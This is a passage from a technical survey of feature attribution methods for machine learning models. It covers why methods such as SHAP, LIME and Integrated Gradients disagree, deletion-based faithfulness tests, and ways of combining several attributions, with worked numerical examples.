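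The most biased method also differed between models. For inputs about causes, it was Integrated Gradients on BERT and SHAP on ModernBERT, where SHAP had a distance of 0.11 and LIME 0.01. A developer therefore can't correct for a method's bias by measuring it once and subtracting it.

Kamp and colleagues observe that the method least like the others was usually also the most biased, and cautiously suggest that outliers are less reliable. This pattern is partly arithmetic, so it doesn't show that the majority is right. If five methods spread their choices fairly evenly and the sixth doesn't, the sixth will be furthest both from the other methods and from an even spread.

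### The impossibility theorem

Some researchers treat disagreement as inevitable, but the theorem they cite, from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), addresses a different question. Sarpong and Commey, for example, cite it when they write that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, so disagreement is "mathematically unavoidable".

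Bilodeau and colleagues prove that attribution methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. Linear means, roughly, that if a model is a sum of simpler models, its attribution is the sum of their attributions. The result holds for moderately rich classes of models, which include neural networks. The tasks they consider include detecting whether a model relies on a spurious feature and advising people how to change an unfavourable decision.

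A model with one feature is enough to show why. Suppose a lender's model scores applicants by income, with a baseline of 0 and an applicant at 1. Compare two possible models:

$$f(x) = x \qquad\qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 3x & \text{if } x \le \tfrac{1}{2} \\ 2 - x & \text{if } x > \tfrac{1}{2} \end{cases}$$

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant, so any complete method gives income an attribution of 1 in both. Yet a slightly higher income would raise the output of $f$ and lower the output of $g$. An adviser who saw only the attribution could not tell which model the lender was using. The plain gradient would distinguish them, since it is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$, but it isn't a complete method, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

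Integrated Gradients and SHAP give the same attributions in this example, and those attributions don't answer the adviser's question. So the theorem doesn't imply that methods must disagree, and it still applies when they agree. It also doesn't show that completeness and linearity are incompatible, since Integrated Gradients has both. Because it is a worst-case result, it shows that these methods can fail to beat guessing, but not that they do so on every trained network and task.

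Nguyen notes that the theorem doesn't cover Integrated Gradients on the mixture-of-experts model, because the method isn't complete there, meaning its scores don't add up to the correct total. But missing that total doesn't make the scores any more informative about the model's behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then querying the model directly. In the lending example, the adviser could run the model with a slightly higher income.

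### Telling a different question from an error

An analyst with two conflicting attributions can start by rerunning both methods with the same target score, eligible tokens and baseline. If the conflict disappears, the original runs measured different things. If it remains, the analyst can write down what each score measures. An occlusion score of −1 for "good" means that deleting the word would raise the target score by 1, which the analyst can check with one run. A Shapley value of 0.5 for the same word is its average effect across many combinations of words, so that run can't refute it.

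Numerical error is often easy to detect. With KernelSHAP or LIME, the analyst can increase the number of samples and see whether the scores still change. With Integrated Gradients, the analyst can increase the number of steps and compare the sum of the scores with the change in output. Any remaining gap could come from a bug or from the model itself. Nguyen found such gaps on a mixture-of-experts model and tested for a bug by running the same code on a linear model, where the correct attributions are known. The code's scores matched them to within one part in 100,000, so a bug did not cause the gaps.

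Disagreement is more worrying when two methods are supposed to compute the same quantity, as with GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP, which correlated only weakly on DistilBERT. Unless they used different baselines, at least one must have approximated that quantity poorly.

In some cases, what counts as an error depends on whether the analyst wants to understand the model or the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticizes many popular methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, for crediting suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the quantity the model predicts. Suppose one sensor records the temperature plus electrical interference, and a second records only the interference. A model can recover the temperature by subtracting the second reading from the first. The second reading is unrelated to the temperature, so crediting it would mislead a scientist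 who wants to know what temperature depends on. But the model uses that reading, so an engineer who wants to know what would happen if the second sensor failed needs an attribution that credits it.

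## Testing an attribution against the model's behaviour

When attribution methods conflict, a majority vote doesn't show which of them is right. Related methods often agree because their calculations are similar, so the outcome depends on which methods the analyst ran. For example, four of the six methods that Krishna and colleagues compared use gradients, and together they would form a majority against LIME and KernelSHAP.

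Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, rated each set of explanations by its average bottleneck distance from all the others. Bottleneck distance measures how much the overall shapes of two sets differ, so this method favours the most typical set. They point out that if most of the candidates are poor, the winner will probably be poor too. With only two candidates, the result is always a tie. To find out which explanation fits the model, an analyst has to change the input and check whether the model responds as the explanation implies.

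### Deleting and restoring words

If an attribution has found the words that a model relied on, deleting them should change the output, and deleting everything else should not. Jay DeYoung and colleagues turned these two expectations into measures in ERASER, a 2020 benchmark. Let $R$ be the $k$ highest-scoring words and $p$ the probability of the original output:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus R) \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(x_R)$$

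Here $x \setminus R$ is the text without the words in $R$, and $x_R$ is the text with only those words. A faithful attribution should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

Suppose a classifier reads the review "dull, tedious, overlong" and treats "dull" and "tedious" as interchangeable:

| Words the classifier reads | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
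| only "overlong" | 0.70 |
| "dull", "tedious" or both | 0.90 |
| "overlong" with "dull", "tedious" or both | 0.95 |

The Shapley values are 0.175 for "dull", 0.175 for "tedious" and 0.10 for "overlong". Occlusion reverses the ranking, giving "overlong" 0.05 and the other two words 0, because it misses redundant words.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency require a choice of $k$. A deletion curve avoids this by removing the words one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and recording the probability after each step. An insertion curve starts from an empty text and adds the words in the same order. The area under each curve summarizes the result. With ties broken in favour of "dull", the two methods score as follows:

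| Test | Better if | Shapley values | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, $k=1$ | high | 0 | 0.05 |
| Sufficiency, $k=1$ | low | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Comprehensiveness, $k=2$ | high | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Sufficiency, $k=2$ | low | 0.05 | 0 |
| Area under deletion curve | low | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Area under insertion curve | high | 0.84 | 0.79 |

Different methods score best on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and on both measures the best method changes when $k$ rises from 1 to 2. Occlusion is bound to do well on comprehensiveness at $k=1$ because it scores each word by the same drop in probability that the test measures, so its success there is not independent evidence in its favour.

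These tests use only the ranking of the words. Infidelity, which Shanklin and colleagues compare with comprehensiveness and sufficiency, tests the scores themselves. It measures how well the scores $\phi$ predict the change in the target score $s$ when the input changes by $I$:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top} I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\big)^2\Big]$$

For deletions, the prediction $\phi^{\top} I$ is the sum of the deleted words' scores. If the test deletes only "overlong", occlusion correctly predicts a drop of 0.05, while the Shapley values predict 0.10. If it deletes all three words, the Shapley values correctly predict a drop of 0.45, while occlusion predicts 0.05. Which method has lower infidelity therefore depends on how many words the test usually deletes.

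### Soft-NC and Soft-NS

Soft-NC and Soft-NS, the normalized soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, use the sizes of the scores without a cut-off. The analyst first rescales the scores to between 0 and 1. Soft-NS then keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, and Soft-NC removes each word with that probability. Both metrics remove a word by setting its embedding to zero.

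Zhao and Shan adapted both measures to text generation. They compare the model's probabilities for the next token, $P$, with its probabilities after the change, $P'$, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_v \big(\sqrt{p_v} - \sqrt{p'_v}\big)^2}$$

They then divide by $\Delta_0$, the distance that results from removing every word:

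$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0} \qquad\qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

Higher values are better for both measures. For example, the distance might be 0.8 when everything is removed, 0.2 when only the important words are kept, and 0.6 when only the important words are removed. Both measures would then equal 0.75.

A worthless attribution can do well on these measures. If every word has a score of 1, Soft-NS keeps the whole input, so $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ is 0 and the result is a perfect 1. Soft-NC removes the whole input and also gives 1.

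In January 2026, Xin Huang and Antoni Chan showed in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that the measures reward high average scores in practice too. They tested eight sets of attributions for film reviews on Llama-3.1-8B. Random scores kept 80 words on average and ranked second on Soft-NS, at 0.132. Integrated Gradients kept only 18 words and scored 0.089.

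Their correction makes every method keep the same expected share of words, $\pi$. It raises each score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For instance, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which lowers the average from 0.50 to 0.36 but keeps the scores in the same order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

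With the correction, random scores came last on Soft-NS for both Llama and Mistral, averaged over five datasets. But on Soft-NC, random scores did better on average than DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Huang and Chan report that attribution methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5. They can't tell whether the methods misrank the most important words or whether the models need more context to do the task.

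Grad-ELLM, the researchers' own method, which combines gradients with attention, had the highest average corrected Soft-NC. Its lead is weak evidence, because for each dataset and model they used the same measures to choose how many of the model's layers it uses. On one of the two smaller models, the lead also depends on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions where Soft-NC values were around 2. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM drops to fourth on that model.

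### The problem of unnatural text

Deleting words produces text unlike anything the model saw in training, which could itself lower the probability. This is the main objection to all these tests, and it also applies to occlusion. The objection is especially strong for sufficiency, which may leave only two words of a 20-word sentence.

Zhao and Shan intended the soft measures to answer this objection, but the measures do little to resolve it. In Huang and Chan's version, each word is either left intact or given an embedding of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any word. They acknowledge that the altered inputs may still differ from natural text.

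Another reply is to train the model on altered inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only relative to a specified set of changes to the input. The scores must predict the effects of those changes within a chosen tolerance, and the model's training must have included inputs changed in the same way. A model trained on text with masked words would meet the second condition for masking. This works for developers who control the training, but it doesn't help someone who wants to explain an existing model.

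A test could also replace words instead of deleting them, using the same weighted average over possible tokens as the attribution method of Shilpika and colleagues. Every input would then be a complete text, and the most natural texts would get the most weight. However, if the rest of the prompt nearly determines a token, as "Hong" does for "Kong", the likely replacement is the same token, so the test removes almost no information.

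A safeguard that takes less computation is to compare each ranking with random ones. If the probability fell only because deletions make the text strange, deleting random words would lower it about as much as deleting the top-ranked words. The comparison isn't perfect, because some deletions make a sentence stranger than others. Still, if deleting a method's top-ranked words lowers the probability no more than deleting random words does, the test doesn't support the method, however large the drop.

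### Tests with a known answer

In a stricter test, researchers use a model whose correct attributions they already know. They can build the model so that only certain tokens matter, as Camburu and colleagues did with their two-part network. Or they can plant a rare token that determines the label in the training data, then confirm that removing it from an input changes the trained model's prediction. A faithful method should rank the planted token first. For a linear model, the correct contributions follow from its coefficients.

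Barr and colleagues used a linear model to test three measures of faithfulness. They started with correct explanations for a synthetic dataset and shuffled a growing share of them, so that each shuffled explanation belonged to the wrong input. A good measure of faithfulness should fall steadily as this share rises. Only ablation did so. It alters features in order of importance and records how much the model's accuracy falls, much like a deletion curve. Bottleneck distance did not fall steadily until half the explanations were wrong. PGI, which records how far the prediction moves when the top $k$ features change slightly, did not fall steadily at all.

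Kamp and colleagues tried a similar check on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, using their classifiers trained on random labels. They expected methods with strong preferences for certain words or positions to score as unfaithful too. But the classifiers themselves may have had such preferences, so the correct attribution is uncertain.

When researchers test attributions on large language models, they often know only where the answer appears in the prompt. Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 prompts, each combining a story passage with a science passage and ending with a question about the science. In one, a passage about a woman returning to her village after a storm is followed by a sentence saying that photosynthesis occurs mainly in leaves, and the question is where photosynthesis occurs. Their measure, Dependent Sentence Attribution, is the total attribution on important words in the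 science passage minus the total on important words in the story. On GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, their own method HETA scored 4.80, ReAGent 3.60 and Integrated Gradients −0.34.

A language model may well know from training that photosynthesis happens in leaves, so it could answer without using the science passage. Pramanik and colleagues would need to delete the passage and check that the answer changes. Their published values also don't fit their definition. They state that the attributions in each prompt add up to 1, and HETA's scores are never negative, so its result can't exceed 1. The published values do exceed 1, so they must be on some other scale.

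### Results on generative models

Huang and Chan also ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests on two sets of film reviews and on BoolQ. They deleted or restored 5% of the tokens at a time and recorded how often the model's answer differed from the original. A good ranking should make the answer change early in deletion and recover early in insertion, so high values are better for deletion and low values for insertion:

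| Method | Llama, deletion | Llama, insertion | Mistral, deletion | Mistral, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.276 | 0.152 | 0.302 | 0.143 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.266 | 0.142 | 0.261 | 0.142 |
| Gradient times input | 0.265 | 0.144 | 0.260 | 0.143 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.245 | 0.153 | 0.252 | 0.152 |
| Saliency | 0.246 | 0.152 | 0.259 | 0.140 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.286 | 0.150 | 0.283 | 0.162 |
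| ReAGent | 0.237 | 0.212 | 0.233 | 0.218 |
| Random scores | 0.231 | 0.213 | 0.238 | 0.224 |

All the methods except ReAGent clearly beat random scores on insertion, but their leads on deletion were smaller. ReAGent barely beat chance, though Huang and Chan limited it to 32 rounds per attribution because it is slow. Value Zeroing, which erases one token's information inside the model and measures the effect, did best on deletion with Llama. It has an advantage on that test because it measures nearly the same thing.

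The averages hide large differences between tasks. On Llama, attention had a better (lower) insertion score than DeepLIFT on long film reviews, 0.085 against 0.124. On BoolQ, attention scored 0.189, close to the 0.209 of random scores, while DeepLIFT scored 0.099. A method that does well on sentiment can therefore do little better than random on question answering with the same model.

Pramanik and colleagues' results are harder to use because they come from the uncorrected measures and include Soft-NS values above 2 and below 0, which the standard formula can't produce. On GPT-J, Integrated Gradients scored higher than ReAGent on Soft-NC for all three of their datasets, the reverse of the order in their test with science passages. HETA led by a wide margin, with a Soft-NC of 10.3 on one dataset where the next best method had 2.05, but some of that lead may come from HETA assigning higher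 scores on average.

Nguyen tested Integrated Gradients with the mixture-of-experts model for which its scores had failed to add up to the change in output. His rule is that a test should change only the tokens eligible for attribution and measure the effect on the original output, instead of letting the model write a new one. He deleted or restored up to 12 tokens and compared each ranking with five random ones. The Integrated Gradients ranking did better than random for 91% of the output tokens when he deleted tokens and 78% when he restored them.

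The size of the completeness gap was only weakly correlated with how far a ranking beat random ones (−0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion), so completeness is a poor substitute for testing the ranking. A ranking can beat random ones and still contain many mistakes, so Nguyen overstates the result in writing that the tests show these rankings to be correct. The rankings could also include formatting tokens, such as the one that marks the beginning of the text. If deleting that token disrupts the model, a ranking may beat random ones just by placing it near the top.

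In April 2026, Tan and colleagues compared AttnLRP with plain gradients and with CP-LRP, an earlier version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers. They took 60 cases in which a model had written a wrong token and masked the highest-scoring input tokens until that token was no longer the model's first choice:

| Method | Average number of tokens masked | Cases in which the model's choice changed |
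|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

The gradient method needed about twice as many tokens as the LRP methods, and it failed in two cases. Tan and colleagues consider the gap between AttnLRP and CP-LRP marginal. They did not include random rankings, so it is unclear how much of the effect would have come from masking a few tokens at random. A changed choice also does not mean that the model would now answer correctly.

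Tan and colleagues also give an example in which the model was told to write a travel itinerary without commas but used one anyway. The LRP methods highlighted "not allowed" and "commas", while the gradient method highlighted "Japan" and "Shakespearean". They conclude that the gradient method is less faithful here, but this is an argument from plausibility. The model broke the instruction, so it may have given "not allowed" and "commas" little weight.

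### Disagreement among the tests

Barr and colleagues also compared their three measures on four real tabular datasets. For each dataset, they explained a logistic regression and a small neural network using three attribution methods with four baselines per method, and added random explanations. The measures' rankings of these explanations had little in common, whichever correlation the researchers used to compare them. Measures of the same property would have ranked the explanations alike.

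A single measure gave different rankings under different settings. Barr and colleagues used PGI to compare Integrated Gradients explanations with different baselines for a neural network that detects spam. A baseline made of examples from the opposite class ranked first when the test changed up to 11 features, a sample of the training data did for 12 to 41, and the median did for more than 41. With small random changes to the features, PGI ranked random explanations above those with the median baseline at one number of changed features.

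Later work has explained this disagreement but not removed it. In a July 2026 review, Sarpong and Commey report that several popular measures of faithfulness correlate weakly, and that the method ranked highest by one is often ranked lowest by another. They recommend using several measures and reporting where they conflict. Reporting the conflicts prevents an analyst from hiding an inconvenient result, but it doesn't determine which result to rely on.

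In November 2026, Shanklin and colleagues proved that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that no further research will identify one correct measure, because each tests a different claim. A list of important words could mean that the output depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it. The purpose of the explanation has to determine which claim matters.

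In one example, a lender refuses a loan. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with room for two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries.

Selecting by comprehensiveness would produce a different notice, because removing both named factors lowers the score by 5.5, while removing missed payments and either of the two interacting factors lowers it by 7. Testing one factor at a time would produce a third notice, which names the short credit history and the heavy use of credit, since correcting either one lowers the score by 4. That notice would help an applicant whose credit use the lender had recorded wrongly. But testing one factor at a time assigns no effect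 to either of two factors when one alone is enough for the full penalty, as with "dull" and "tedious".

### What a passed test supports

If two methods conflict and only one passes a deletion test, the analyst can infer that, for this input and this way of deleting words, the output depends more on that method's top words than on the other's. The analyst then has good reason to investigate those words first, provided the ranking also does better on the test than random rankings.

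A good result from deleting the top-scoring words doesn't confirm the rest of the attribution. When Attanasio and colleagues ran this test on "Great movie for a great nap!", SHAP did much better than LIME. This supports SHAP's high scores for the two "great"s, but not its score of 0 for "nap". A developer can test whether "nap" matters by changing that word alone and seeing what happens to the probability.

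Failing the test also doesn't prove that the other method is wrong. Its top words may be redundant, or its scores may measure something the test doesn't. If both methods beat random rankings by similar margins, the conflict remains unresolved, and the analyst should report both attributions. Analysts should also choose the test and the cut-off before seeing any results, because in the "dull, tedious, overlong" example they could make either method win by choosing a test and cut-off that favour it.

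## Combining several attribution methods

Two attributions can conflict even when tests show that both beat random rankings. Some researchers respond by merging the outputs of several methods into one attribution, hoping that the errors will cancel out or that the result will be harder to manipulate. Errors do cancel under some conditions, but merging can also produce a score without a clear meaning.

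### Averaging scores and ranks

The analyst first has to put the methods' scores on a common scale. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *MESD*, divide each score by the sum of all the scores' sizes, which preserves the signs. Min–max scaling, which Pratama and Tseng (2026) use in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, turns the lowest score into 0 and the highest into 1. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, drop the signs and divide by the largest size. Applied to the SHAP and LIME scores for "Great movie for a great nap!", the three scales give these averages:

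| Word | Signed, divided by the sum | Min–max | Unsigned, divided by the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| movie | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| for | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| a | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| great | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| nap | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ! | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

Each scale ranks a different word first, with "nap" narrowly ahead in the signed column. No word has a larger absolute score than the second "great" in either method, but its score supports the prediction in SHAP and opposes it in LIME, so its signed average is zero. Min–max scaling is a poor choice for signed scores because it moves the zero point. For example, the word "for" has a negligible LIME score of 0.03, which becomes 0.66 after scaling.

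Averaging ranks instead of scores avoids having to choose a scale. In the simplest scheme that Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023) describe in *AGREE*, the analyst ranks the features separately for each method, then averages each feature's ranks. SHAP ranks "nap" last of the seven words and LIME ranks it second, so its average rank is 4.5. That puts it fourth, behind "movie", although neither method ranks it there. Other rules give extra weight to the top of each list. If a word earns one point for first place, a quarter of a point for second, a ninth for third and so on, "nap" overtakes "movie".

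The Kemeny–Young rule picks the ranking that reverses as few of the methods' pairwise orderings as possible. With only two methods, every disputed pair is a tie, so the rule can't settle any of their disagreements.

A more cautious approach keeps only the features that several methods select. It keeps "movie" and the second "great" from the top three words of SHAP and LIME, or nothing if the signs must also match. Requiring agreement can also discard words that matter. In the review "dull, tedious, overlong", the model uses all three words, but occlusion ranks "overlong" first and Shapley values rank it last, so the two methods share no top word. Keeping every word that at least one method selects avoids this loss, but the list grows with each method and includes each method's mistakes.

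### Weighting methods by quality

An unweighted average gives a poor method as much influence as a good one. Pirie and colleagues therefore also weight each method by its average agreement with the others. They measure agreement by the overlap between top features, or by whether inputs with similar explanations under one method also have similar explanations under another.

Weighting each method by its agreement with the others favours large families of similar methods, as a majority vote does. Suppose four of six methods are gradient methods with a pairwise agreement of 0.6, and every other pair has an agreement of 0.25. The gradient methods would have 67% of the total weight in a plain average, and 79% after weighting by agreement.

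Laura Rieger and Lars Kai Hansen proposed in 2019 to divide each feature's average score by its standard deviation across methods, which reduces the scores of features that the methods disagree about. However, the formula also rewards agreement that a feature is unimportant. A feature with scores of 0.10 and 0.11 gets 21, while one with scores of 0.5 and 0.9 gets 3.5. (A small constant in the denominator limits this effect.)

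Measuring quality directly seems better than relying on agreement. Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, do this for LIME, SHAP and Anchor, a method that finds a rule under which the prediction stays the same:

1. Measure the complexity, faithfulness and stability of each method's explanation.
2. Imagine an ideal explanation with the best value on every measure and a worst one with the poorest value on every measure. Compute each explanation's distance $d^+$ from the ideal and $d^-$ from the worst.
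3. Give each method the weight $d^-/(d^+ + d^-)$.
4. Let each method award a feature its weight divided by the square of the feature's rank, and add up the awards.

They tested this with random forests on tabular data. Their complexity measure is flawed because it depends only on the set of ranks in an explanation. Any ranking of $d$ features without ties uses the ranks 1 to $d$, so all such explanations get the same value. Their standard for success is also low, because they mainly wanted the combined explanation to avoid being the worst on any measure, and a mediocre compromise can easily do that.

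### Optimized weights

Decker and colleagues instead search for the weights that give the combined attribution the best possible quality, and they do so separately for every prediction. If $\phi^1, \ldots, \phi^k$ are the attributions from $k$ methods, the combined attribution is

$$\phi^{\omega} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \omega_i \phi^i \qquad \text{with } \omega_i \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_i \omega_i = 1$$

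Their default objective adds infidelity, the error in predicting what happens when parts of the input change, to sensitivity, the change in the attribution when the input receives a little noise $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_{\omega}\;\; \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi^{\omega}(x) - [f(x) - f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\Big[\lVert \phi^{\omega}(x) - \phi^{\omega}(x+\varepsilon)\rVert^2\Big]$$

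Both terms are quadratic in the weights, so standard software can find the global optimum. An analyst can also minimize only one term, but minimizing sensitivity alone is risky because a constant explanation would receive all the weight.

The phrase "not good" shows how combining methods can lower infidelity. Suppose the test deletes "not", "good" or both words, with equal probability. Occlusion scores the words −4 and −1, which predicts both single deletions exactly but is off by 3 when both words are deleted, for an infidelity of 3. Shapley values (−2.5 and 0.5) predict the double deletion exactly but are off by 1.5 on each single deletion, for an infidelity of 1.5. The plain average of the two methods has an infidelity of 1.125. The best weights are one third for occlusion and two thirds for Shapley values, which score "not" −3 and "good" 0, for an infidelity of 1.

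Decker and colleagues prove that such gains are systematic. For any quality measure $Q$ of this squared-error kind, where lower is better,

$$Q(\phi^{\omega}) = \sum_i \omega_i\, Q(\phi^i) - \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\Big[\sum_i \omega_i \lVert \gamma(\phi^i - \phi^{\omega})\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here $\gamma$ extracts the quantity that the measure checks, such as the sum of the deleted words' scores. The last term is never negative, so the combination is at least as good as the weighted average of the individual qualities. The gain is larger when the methods differ more. For the plain average in the example, the individual qualities average 2.25 and the gain is 1.125.

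The equation doesn't promise that a combination will beat the best single method. The optimal weights can't do worse than that method, because they are free to give it all the weight. In practice, however, the analyst has to estimate them from a limited number $m$ of test changes. A second theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated weights miss the optimum by at most

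$$C\sqrt{\frac{4\ln(16k/\delta)}{m}}$$

The constant $C$ is at least five times the largest squared error that any of the methods can make on a single test change. Decker and colleagues used seven methods and 50 test changes. At 95% confidence, this makes the bound at least 3.9 times that largest error, which guarantees nothing because the combination's error can't be that large. The bound could rule something out only with more than 770 test changes.

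The experiments are better evidence that 50 changes are enough. They used 500 ImageNet photographs and evaluated the weights on 200 new changes. Lower values are better:

| Image model | Measure | Best single method | Plain average | Weights optimized for the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | sensitivity | 0.483 | 0.529 | 0.410 |
| MobileNetV2 | sensitivity | 0.747 | 0.586 | 0.505 |
| ResNet18 | infidelity | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 |
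| DeiT | infidelity | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 |

The optimized weights beat every individual method on the measure they targeted, for all five models tested with each measure. The plain average did worse than the best individual method on infidelity for all five models, and on sensitivity for four of the five. But an analyst who doesn't measure quality won't know which method is best, and a plain average is at least safer than picking the worst.

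The guarantee covers only the measure that the analyst optimizes, and the gains didn't always carry over to a different test of faithfulness. Decker and colleagues also removed the highest-scoring pixels from the photographs and measured the fall in ResNet18's confidence, averaged over removals of 10% to 90%. With weights optimized for infidelity, the fall was 9.50, slightly less than with the plain average (9.57) or the best single method (9.84). Weights optimized for sensitivity did best, at 10.37.

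For many of the methods, the best weight varied from nearly 0 to nearly 1 between photographs, so an analyst can't compute the weights once and reuse them. On ResNet18, finding the weights took 0.75 seconds for infidelity and 7.5 seconds for sensitivity, which requires every method to explain many noisy copies of the photograph. A language model would take longer, especially with methods that need hundreds of runs per explanation. Decker and colleagues also discard the signs of the scores, so their combined map can't show whether a word such as "not" counted for or against an output.

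In the example, fitting a linear formula directly to the three deletions, while requiring it to match the full input, also gives −3 and 0. Optimizing for infidelity is therefore a restricted form of LIME that chooses one weight per method instead of one per feature. This restriction is useful when there are thousands of pixels and only 50 test changes.

### Multiplying attention by gradients

An average gives a token a fairly high score if just one method rates it highly. Multiplication is stricter, since a score near zero from either method brings the product close to zero. Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, noticed that attention and gradient times input often chose different tokens and rarely failed in the same way. Their method, AttInGrad, multiplies the two:

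$$a_i = A_i \cdot \left\lVert x_i \odot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert_2$$

$A_i$ is the attention weight on token $i$ in the model's last layer, and the second factor is the size of gradient times input for that token's embedding. Because the second factor has no sign, the product doesn't show whether the token raised or lowered the model's output. For "not good", with attention weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and gradient-times-input sizes of 4 and 1, the products are 2.8 and 0.3.

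Edin and colleagues developed AttInGrad for medical coding, in which hospital staff read a patient's records and assign codes for diagnoses and procedures from over 140,000 possibilities. A model can suggest codes, but someone still has to find the evidence for each one. The researchers trained a model on about 48,000 hospital discharge summaries and compared its attributions with passages that human annotators had marked as evidence in 61 others. The F1 score combines the share of highlighted tokens that the annotators had marked with the share of marked tokens that the method highlighted:

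| Method | F1 score (%) | Standard deviation over ten training runs | Explanations with nothing highlighted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 31.6 | 1.2 | 9.5 |
| Attention | 36.6 | 5.3 | 21.1 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Attention, model trained on marked evidence | 42.2 | 3.7 | 13.5 |

AttInGrad's explanations were nearly as plausible as those of a model trained on human-marked evidence, which is expensive to collect. Edin and colleagues also ran deletion tests, in which AttInGrad beat attention on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. It beat the gradient methods on comprehensiveness but was slightly worse on sufficiency.

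Much of AttInGrad's gain in plausibility over attention comes from ignoring punctuation. Attention often gave high scores to tokens without letters or digits, which made up 32% of all tokens but only 6% of the marked evidence. Setting these scores to zero raised attention's F1 from 36.5 to 40.2, about three quarters of the way to AttInGrad's 41.5. The same filter raised AttInGrad's F1 to 42.4, so multiplication probably helps in other ways too, although the 2.2-point difference between the filtered methods is smaller than the variation between training runs.

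Edin and colleagues suspect that the model moves information from meaningful words to the positions of punctuation marks, where the last layer reads it. If so, multiplication can lower a comma's score but can't restore credit to the word the information came from, because that word gets little attention in the last layer and its product stays low.

### When averaging reduces error

Averaging has a clear justification when several methods estimate the same true score and make partly independent errors. If each of $m$ methods has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two methods have a correlation of $r$, the variance of the average is

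$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{m}\right)$$

Averaging four methods with independent errors reduces the variance to a quarter of a single method's. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of $r = 0.6$, the variance falls only to 0.7 times a single method's, so the typical error shrinks by 16%. At that correlation, adding more methods can't bring the variance below 0.6 times a single method's.

Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the methods share. For example, LIME and L2X both missed the word "gorgeous" in Camburu and colleagues' test, so averaging them would have preserved the mistake. An analyst also can't infer $r$ from the agreement between the methods' scores, because that agreement may come from shared errors.

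Decker and colleagues also found that adding methods to the combination had limited benefits on photographs. Adding a third method lowered sensitivity from 0.52 to 0.43, but adding four more lowered it only to 0.41. The third method was also the most stable of the seven on its own, so the early gain may reflect its quality rather than the number of methods. They recommend combining diverse methods, and found that three gradient methods and three perturbation methods together did better than either group alone, though the combined group also had twice as many methods.

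The voting rules depend on similar assumptions. In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, Xu, Anguita and colleagues note that guarantees for these rules usually require independent rankings that scatter around one true ranking, with large departures exponentially less likely than small ones. Attributions of the same model are never fully independent. The researchers found that independence made little difference, but they tested this by training separate models on separate data, so their result doesn't show whether several methods make independent errors on one model.

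They then combined ten attribution methods for image classifiers and masked the 20 highest-ranked patches of each image. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the model's remaining performance (lower is better) was 0.34 with the best single method, 0.37 with a plain average, and 0.35 with averaged ranks. Averaging ranks gave 0.31 when they kept only the top explanations that fitted the assumed scatter.

Xu and colleagues credit this improvement to meeting the assumption, but some of it may come from dropping poor explanations. The gain also depends on the measure. None of the filtered combinations matched the best single method on ImageNet when scored by whether masking changes the model's prediction.

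### What a combined score means

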